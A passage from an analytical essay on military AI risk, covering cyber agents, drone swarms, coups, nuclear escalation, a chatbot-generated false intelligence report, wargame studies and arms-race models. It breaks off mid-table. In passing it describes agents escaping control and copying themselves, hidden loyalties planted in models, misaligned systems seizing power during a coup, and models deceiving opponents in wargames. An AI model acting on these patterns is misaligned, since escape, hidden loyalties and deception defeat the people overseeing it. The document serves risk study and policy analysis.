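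Sceptics put most weight on AI's need for human maintainers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one argument that AI will become superintelligent before it can do without human infrastructure, so it would not survive a collapse of civilisation, but some people would. This gives a far-sighted system good reason not to kill the people who maintain it. The argument is weaker if the system can keep those people alive and under its control, and it does not apply to a person who wants to use AI to cause mass death and does not care whether the AI survives.

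*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, makes the related objection that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, or leave people alive with no say over their future, which is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. A commenter replied that RAND had chosen its narrow scope on purpose, and that its critics ought to describe a strategy an AI could use. The Dutch example is also weak because a German army was already in the country when Rotterdam was bombed. A threat of force works only if there is force behind it, and an AI system would have to acquire that force.

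Extinction is a far higher threshold than defence planners need. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) defines a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, across several regions, within minutes to several years. A large nuclear war would easily exceed that threshold, and so would pandemics far milder than the ones RAND considered.

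### Military cyber agents

Some researchers think software alone could do catastrophic damage by attacking the services that keep people alive. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, discuss AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, but they argued that existing tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack separately, and that what was missing was a reliable component to direct them. If they are right, such agents are closer than superintelligence.

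States have reasons to build military AI agents. Threatening to cut off an enemy's electricity, fuel or water is a way to coerce it, so designers would probably build agents to attack those targets. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed or cut off. Dubber and Lazar expect the resulting competition to push states into fielding agents before testing them properly.

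The main argument is that a cyber agent could be harder to stop than an armed drone once people lose control of it. A rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so it is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. A cyber agent needs neither, and could copy itself to machines in many countries or divide itself among them, so defenders who cleaned one network could not be sure they had finished. People might lose control because a misaligned agent escaped during development or because human error caused a deployment to go wrong. If the software leaked, criminals could also use it to cause harm deliberately.

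Dubber and Lazar concede that running one model across scattered, unreliable machines would be slow and hard to coordinate, but call this an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years. They also answer three objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision | Network traffic follows fixed formats that software reads easily, and two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did over $14 billion of damage in 2017 |
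| Copying a large model would attract attention | Thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-resourced organisations without timely detection |
| States could ban such agents | Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, inspection would spoil the secrets they rely on, and leaked code spreads quickly |

Some of these replies are weaker than others. Stealing a large file unnoticed is easier than running a large model unnoticed, because the model needs powerful processors for as long as it operates, and their owners may notice the electricity bill. The worms of 2017 were costly, but the affected organisations recovered. The claim that failing infrastructure would lead to mass death is also poorly supported. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe broadly, placing at the lower end the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed fewer than a quarter of a million people. An agent could therefore cause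 a catastrophe by their definition and still fall far short of the million deaths that Maas and colleagues use as a threshold. To kill that many people, it would probably have to keep power or water off in several regions for weeks while engineers worked to restore them by hand.

The break-in at Hugging Face a year later strengthened the part of the case about capability, because nobody had designed the agents involved as weapons. It did not test the claim that an agent could survive on other people's machines, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. Dubber and Lazar propose separated networks, manual controls and paper backups, which would be useful even if that claim were wrong because they would also protect a water company against ordinary hackers. Operators have neglected these measures mainly because they cost money.

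### What military access changes

Access to armed forces would help an AI system with much of RAND's list, though it would not give the system a motive. An AI system outside the military would have to build, buy or steal weapons. The military already has missiles, aircraft and drones, along with networks that carry orders to them. A system might not need to control a weapon directly if it could place a false order or a false target in the right channel, because military staff train to act quickly on information from properly authorised channels. Of the other requirements, access would help least with survival without maintainers, because people still have to run the generators and stores on bases.

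Secrecy makes concealment easier and also hides ordinary faults. Other companies could learn from the Hugging Face incident because outside investigators published most of what they found. If a similar failure happened on a classified network, it might be known only to one unit and a contractor that did not want to publicise it. Another unit could then keep using the same model in the same way.

Commanders also have reasons to hand AI systems decisions that a civilian office would leave to people. When an enemy's software reacts in seconds, officers are under pressure not to check each step, and an analyst with too much imagery to review will come to rely on the software that sorted it. Similar reasoning appears in national policy. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach",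 as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026. Its use of general-purpose models has grown especially fast. GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI, opened in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, a senior official says that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. He says that 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel now use the portal, and that about half a million of those users turn to generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham reported a headline figure of more than two million users in a single week. The official's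 figure is close to the early July count and may have been out of date.

The portal started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes the additions as a move deeper into everyday military work. Oliverio (2026) explains in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT handles sensitive but unclassified information. That limit is unlikely to hold for frontier models in general, since the official quoted by Harper said the Pentagon would also put them on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are even more tightly restricted.

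Most of this is office work, such as drafting supply memos, and a chatbot used that way cannot launch weapons. The user numbers mainly measure how quickly the Pentagon came to depend on models that civilian companies trained for the general public. Two other figures are more relevant to loss of control. By April 2026, staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, which can take steps on their own. Harper reports that more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines military data and helps staff find targets. If many such tools run on one general-purpose model, a flaw in the model can appear in all of them at once, whereas a fault in one type of radar affects only that type.

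Buyers may not be well prepared to find such flaws. Maas and colleagues observed in 2023 that many armed forces still lacked clear ethics or safety standards for procuring and developing AI. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that it scared him to see AI being put into everything, though he was talking mainly about a shortage of computing power.

### Whether drone swarms could be a global catastrophe

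Autonomous weapon systems alarm the public more than any other form of military AI, and campaigners have compared large swarms of them to weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues tested this comparison against their threshold of a million deaths and concluded that swarms were unlikely to reach it in the near future, whether a state or a terrorist group used them.

Cost is a weaker barrier to mass drone attacks than it may seem. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has suggested that a small drone able to kill one person might cost $100. If half the drones failed, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 of them, or $20 million, which he doubled to $40 million to pay for delivery. At the same rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, about what the United States would pay for eight Minuteman III missiles with their warheads at the price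 Maas and colleagues give. Nuclear weapons would kill more people for the same money, but a state that cannot obtain fissile material might find drones easier to get.

Building enough drones and getting them to their targets is harder. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 estimate that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones in the following decade, compared with some five million consumer drones sold in 2020. Those figures are now badly out of date because both sides in the war in Ukraine have built small attack drones in enormous quantities. Two million is no longer an absurd number for a state at war. But a $100 drone has little range and carries almost nothing, so an attacker would have to bring millions of them close to their victims, in several regions, without provoking an effective defence. An attack using larger drones with heavier weapons would need fewer of them,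 but the supply of weapons would then become the limit.

A terrorist group would struggle to prepare a drone swarm large enough for mass killing without being detected. It might do more harm by using fewer drones to spread a chemical or biological agent, or to attack a nuclear power station. In those cases most of the danger comes from the agent or the target, and Maas and colleagues found the research too preliminary to say how far it could spread. Nuclear-armed states have little reason to assemble a swarm for mass killing, though they may want one for other purposes. In 2020 the US Navy was discussing how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones.

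These calculations all assume that the attacker has to acquire the swarm. An intruder who took over an existing fleet would not have to pay for it, and neither would a misaligned system that already controlled one. The swarm could then be as large as any fleet a government had built and connected to a common network. Maas and colleagues also allow for the possibility that a government could use a swarm for repression or genocide inside its own borders, which would not require global reach.

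### Coups with fewer soldiers

Rulers have usually needed willing soldiers to use force against their own people. In August 1991, members of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If software flies the drones, monitors the population and does much of the government's work, whoever controls the software needs far fewer people to cooperate.

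They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI systems answer to the leader personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in every test until it was time to act on that loyalty. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack other people's computers before anyone else had comparable systems.

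These are cases of misuse, because the AI does what someone has asked. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* defines misuse the same way, and its examples include an aligned AI system waging an extinction-level war and AI tools that make a totalitarian government permanently stable. A coup in one country would normally be far less severe than either.

Davidson and colleagues propose both legal and technical safeguards. Developers and governments would adopt rules against using AI for a coup, and would train military systems to put the law ahead of any individual's orders. Independent examiners would search models for hidden loyalties, and stronger security would make tampering harder. Several bodies would share access to the most powerful capabilities and oversee one another. GenAI.mil already offers models from three companies, which is a small step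 towards shared access, but a variety of office chatbots would give little protection if one supplier provided the software for most of the weapons.

Armed forces are nowhere near this point. People still fuel, arm, repair and guard almost everything, and they can refuse. That is a reason to write the rules now, before machines do more of this work, but it also means the argument applies to a possible future force, not the present one.

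The safeguards also create problems. After a disputed election, the law may not settle who the lawful commander is, and a military system trained to obey the law would have to take a side or stop working. A system that refuses orders it considers illegal also brings back the conflict between doing what is right and staying under human control, and an enemy might learn to trigger the refusal. Sharing powerful capabilities among more bodies makes a monopoly less likely but creates more places from which they could be stolen.

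A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* warned that misaligned AI systems used in such a coup could very easily take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems with the seizure of power, and could not easily use other people to keep them in check at the same time. This risk ought to discourage a cautious plotter, but only one who believes misalignment is a real possibility.

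## How AI errors and speed could turn a crisis into nuclear war

An AI error could lead to a global catastrophe more directly through nuclear weapons than through drone swarms or coups, because states already keep nuclear weapons ready to fire. Maas and colleagues thought AI combined with nuclear weapons was much more dangerous than swarms. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Smoke from burning cities could kill many more by cooling the climate and ruining harvests. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that even 100 warheads would put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though other scientists dispute the climate models behind such figures.

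Such a war could start without a misaligned AI system. A state might start one deliberately because AI had given it, or seemed to have given it, an advantage. Maas and colleagues also describe three kinds of escalation that neither side intends. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on false information. In catalytic escalation, an outsider tricks two nuclear states into fighting, which is a form of misuse. In accidental escalation, human mistakes and machine faults combine to launch weapons without a properly informed decision.

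### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and fire its weapons. Arrangements differ between countries, but most have some version of six steps.

| Step | What people do | Where AI could enter | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Watch for launches by satellite and radar | Sorting signals | The software takes something harmless for a missile |
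| Warning | Decide whether to pass on an alarm | Scoring how likely an attack is | An officer accepts a confident but wrong score |
| Assessment | Compare the alarm with other intelligence | Searching and summarising reports | A false or forged report appears to confirm the alarm |
| Advice | Give the leader options | Drafting options and predicting the enemy's response | The leader hears a bad option first and has no time to question it |
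| Order | Decide whether to fire | Authorising a launch | A false alarm leads straight to an attack |
| Release | Check the order and launch | Choosing targets or attack patterns | Nobody reviews the targets, or an intruder interferes with the order |

Maas and colleagues describe six pathways by which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. The most obvious is letting AI make nuclear decisions, either by authorising a launch or by drawing up target lists after a leader has ordered one. They knew of no state that had done this. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If staff switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, once its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior defence officials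 have said that a human will always take part in the decision.

A second pathway is time pressure. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers (2026), estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which the commentary says rely on AI for guidance, could cut that to less than ten minutes because they steer around sensors and defences. Infrared satellites would still see the launch, so leaders would mostly lose time to work out where the weapon was going. Leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them later. Maas and colleagues add that even a nonexistent AI system could cause this pressure if the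 other side believed it existed.

The third pathway is the use of AI in equipment that is not usually thought of as nuclear. A state could keep AI out of its warning centres but still use it in the electricity grid that powers them, the computers that hold its intelligence or the vehicles that transport its warheads. The fourth pathway is false information. Forged video or invented reports could mislead analysts at the assessment step, and a third country or a terrorist group could plant them. AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and circulated them.

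Fifth, attackers could use AI to break into command and control systems, whether or not those systems contain any AI. The intrusion might be dangerous even if the intruder had no interest in nuclear weapons. For example, some of China's forces serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, so an attack on one of their conventional networks could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Last, other military AI could affect the nuclear balance. If cheap underwater drones could follow missile submarines, the country that owned the drones might think it could destroy an enemy's arsenal in one blow. The enemy might then think it had to fire first, even if the drones were there only to watch.

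The Pentagon has already considered using a frontier model during a missile attack. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked Anthropic whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States. The official said Anthropic's chief executive replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Shooting down a missile is very different from launching one, but both depend on the same warnings and leave very little time to check them.

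### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust. The first step in the chain had failed, and the second depended on Petrov, who was under instructions to report the alarm to his superiors.

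Luisa Rodriguez retells the episode in her introduction to an interview with Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Petrov had a "funny feeling" about the alarm and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he treated the warning as a malfunction. Rodriguez writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to make their own decisions, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a very tense point in the Cold War, after their own warning centre had reported incoming missiles.

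Petrov relied on his own idea of what an American first strike would look like, which was not in the satellite data. The system also helped by showing him a missile count he could find odd. Software that combined many sources and reported a single figure, such as a 97 per cent chance of attack, would have given him less to doubt.

A good AI system might have prevented the alarm by learning to recognise reflected sunlight. This is a good reason to use AI at the sensing step, since fewer false alarms mean fewer chances for a person to judge one wrongly. But developers would have to rely largely on simulations and could not be sure how the system would handle an event they had not imagined, a problem Wiener raised in 1960. After years without a false alarm, its operators might also be less inclined to question one.

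### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources familiar with it.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which the analyst gave to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this conclusion up in the usual format for military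 intelligence and circulated it.

The report caused immediate alarm. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations analyst with catching the error, while Ynet and Schuler credit officials.

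The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

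Four days after the story appeared, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators wanted inspectors general given unrestricted access to investigate. The senators also cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

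On CNN's account, this was an error that people acted on, with no sign that the chatbot had aims of its own or that anyone was trying to deceive the military. The failure came at the assessment step, and a person stopped it, as in 1983. But Petrov knew a machine had raised his alarm. The officers who received the ship report apparently did not know a chatbot had identified the cargo, because the second use of AI had put its conclusion in the format of ordinary intelligence, which they were used to trusting. CNN also reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Requiring analysts to mark AI-assisted findings and attach the original documents would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

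It is uncertain how close this came to war, let alone nuclear war. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting or by seizing an American ship, and either government could still have backed down. The remark about almost starting a war is one anonymous person's judgement. The episode does show that a chatbot's mistake can pass through an intelligence system and set armed forces in motion. Officials had time to check the report again, which they might not have had if it had concerned a missile.

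### Automation bias under pressure

Armed forces had problems with trusting machines too much long before chatbots existed. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew fired and killed both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A human decided to fire, but had little time or reason to question the system's classification.

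Experience with AI affects how people respond to its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task in which some received suggestions from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them too trusting. Many of the Pentagon's new chatbot users may also know only a little about AI. However, the participants were members of the public doing an exercise, with no responsibility for the result.

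Reports from Gaza suggest that pressure for speed can turn human review into a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although officers knew the system was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts examine each target independently.

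Distrust of warning systems is also dangerous. An officer who assumed every alarm was false would be useless in a real attack, and a state that feared its officers would ignore warnings might automate more of the process. Staff therefore need training in when a system is likely to be wrong, and enough time to use that knowledge. Nuclear warning staff could practise with alarms that are false in unfamiliar ways, and the software could show them the evidence behind each conclusion as well as a confidence level.

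### Language models in wargames

Researchers have run simulated crises to learn what advice language models might give in a real one. An early and much-cited study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). Eight copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The study tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

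All five models escalated to some degree, even from the peaceful start, and they tended to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model more helpful and cautious. One of its explanations for a nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Developers do not sell models in that state for ordinary use, and all five are now obsolete. The experiment remains useful mainly as evidence that later training greatly affects how a model behaves.

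*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated the same teams. The models' responses matched the experts' on the broad course of action but differed significantly on particular choices, including the appropriate level of violence. The models' answers also depended on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first.

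Those discussions were too harmonious to be realistic. When the researchers told a model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, its decisions did not change significantly. If planners used models as stand-ins for foreign leaders, a simulated cabinet that never really argues would give them a poor idea of how a real one might behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games across 329 turns. The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could also announce one intention and then act differently, which they did to deceive their opponents.

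AI Frontiers repeats the widely reported figure that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure means that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, not that 95 per cent of the models' decisions were nuclear attacks. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or gave an opponent what it wanted, and threats led to retaliation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. This bears directly on the worry about speed, because real crises also have deadlines.

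None of these experiments predicts what a deployed system would do. The researchers wrote the rules and the list of options, and including many nuclear options may encourage a player to escalate. A model may recognise that it is in a game, where nobody dies and where it has learned from fiction to expect a dramatic ending. Payne's games also had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Most importantly, a model playing a head of state chooses what to do, whereas a military model would more often answer narrow questions from staff who could reject its answers.

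The experiments are more informative about advice than about launch decisions. If a small change in the prompt or the deadline can change what a model recommends, an officer who asks it once may mistake an unstable answer for a reliable one. A defence ministry could test for this by giving a model the same crisis in many wordings, with and without time limits, and comparing its answers with those of experienced staff. The model should fail the test if its recommendation on nuclear use depends on the wording.

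### Whether a government would let AI decide

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI order a launch. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. American law calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on that principle in 2024. The commentary's main argument is that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a leader who proposed it would probably soon lose office.

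Armed forces also have little practical need for AI in nuclear decisions. They want AI to find moving targets in a fast conventional war, whereas most nuclear targets are large and planners chose them long ago. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

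This case is convincing about the final order in ordinary times, but less so about a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. Perimeter belonged to an authoritarian government that guarded its power closely, and it was meant to make retaliation possible if the people entitled to order it were dead. A weaker nuclear state that worried about a sudden strike could have the same motive today. It would also have a reason to tell its enemies about the system, since a secret one could not deter them.

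Keeping the order in human hands does not protect the earlier steps. AI Frontiers agrees, and argues that people are more likely to go to war because AI has deceived them, rushed them or made them overconfident. A leader who would never let software decide might still rely on a summary without knowing software had written it. A promise of human control over launches would not have applied to the report on the Chinese ship. To prevent that kind of mistake, a government would also need rules about the evidence that reaches the leader.

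### Whether talk of rogue AI is a distraction

Some critics think that warnings about AI escaping control draw attention away from errors like this one. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argued that politicians, the press and the technology industry were preoccupied with whether rogue AI would end humanity, while few people asked the Pentagon that question. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger, and a colleague had put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent. Biddle objected that such predictions remain vague about how this would happen. The ship incident involved an existing kind of product under direct human supervision, and he thought it could have led to extinction.

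Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complains that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignores data centres and "AI war machines" while executives grow rich. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises a Guardian article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry. They argue that policymakers focus on hypothetical superintelligence and overlook the more immediate danger of unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

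The critics are right that the two problems need partly different remedies. Research on a model's hidden goals would not have corrected the ship report, but an analyst with the original manifest might have. A defence ministry that funded the research but neglected such checks would be ignoring a failure that has reportedly already happened. Biddle's claim about extinction is much weaker. It depends on a boarding leading to war, the war becoming nuclear and the nuclear war killing everyone, a chain no more precise than the scenarios he criticises. RAND expected survivors even if all the world's warheads were fired.

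It is also hard to show that one worry has displaced the other. Senior senators requested investigations within days of the ship story, in the same month as the alarm over rogue AI. Biddle himself discusses the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, comparing them to a guided missile veering off course. He thinks commentators were wrong to read bad intentions into them. But the argument from misalignment does not require malice, and it is reasonable to worry about a missile that finds its own way around obstacles.

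People who fear errors and people who fear misalignment can support many of the same precautions, such as tests under realistic pressure before deployment, limits on what a system can access, records that let someone trace a conclusion to its source, and a slower pace where mistakes could start a war. A military that cannot tell when a chatbot has made an innocent mistake would also struggle to notice one that is misleading it. But reducing errors can still conflict with guarding against misalignment. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes like the one about the ship, but staff would then check it less, making deception by a misaligned model harder to catch.

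The Pentagon's policy favours speed. Schuler notes that it has principles requiring military AI to be traceable and reliable, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million personnel leading AI models and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A requirement to check a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo before sending aircraft would be one such barrier.

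## Why states might race despite a shared risk

Governments that want to remove such barriers usually say that a rival will not wait. Two governments can both believe that hurrying might end in a catastrophe for their own citizens and still hurry, because each fears what the other would do with a lead. Simple mathematical models of this situation give different results on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow a race, mostly because of a few assumptions that a reader can check by hand.

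### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if no state is aggressive. Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in their RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

AI capabilities can often be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds security flaws can help its owner repair software or break into someone else's. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the model helped fix more security bugs in the Firefox browser in one month than were fixed in all of 2025. A Chinese analyst quoted in the paper said the other side had "suddenly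 mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic similarly feared that the Chinese Communist Party could have used the model against American infrastructure if a Chinese company had built it first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts can count planes and missiles but have only imprecise ways of measuring what an AI system can do. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and a cautious one will plan for the worse possibility. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether this period of uncertainty before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself.

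Trying to slow a rival's AI development can look as threatening to the rival as speeding up one's own. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. This was a moderator's judgement in a game, so it is weak evidence about what China would do.

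A misaligned superintelligence would threaten the state that built it as well as its rival, whereas missiles mainly threaten the other side. This gives both states a reason for restraint that most arms races lack.

### What the teams choose in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 gives up 0.7 points and, if it wins, runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

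A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The calculation is shortest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose there are *n* teams with enmity *e*, the maximum capability is *μ*, and everyone has chosen safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

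- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The gain and loss balance when safety is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety (*s* = 1) if *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. More enmity (*e*) lowers safety because losing hurts more. More teams (*n*) also lower it, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to protect the value of a win. A larger *μ* raises safety because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

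The formulas for all three information cases give the following risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information does harm in this model because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety.

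There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, publishing every team's capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. This is because the winner is more likely to be a strong team, which has no need to take risks.

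None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on these scales. The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI. It can show how carelessly states might race, but studying whether they would race at all requires a model in which they can choose to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0. If both pause, each gets 50, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by *C*, and its probability is 10 per cent if only one state races and 15 per cent if both do. These numbers are invented for illustration.

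A state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of winning safely and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1*C* = 90 − 0.1*C*. The state that paused wins nothing but faces the same risk, so its expected value is −0.1*C*. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 85 per cent and each state is equally likely to win, so each has an expected value of 0.85 × 50 − 0.15*C* = 42.5 − 0.15*C*.

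| A state's expected result | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 50 | −0.1*C* |
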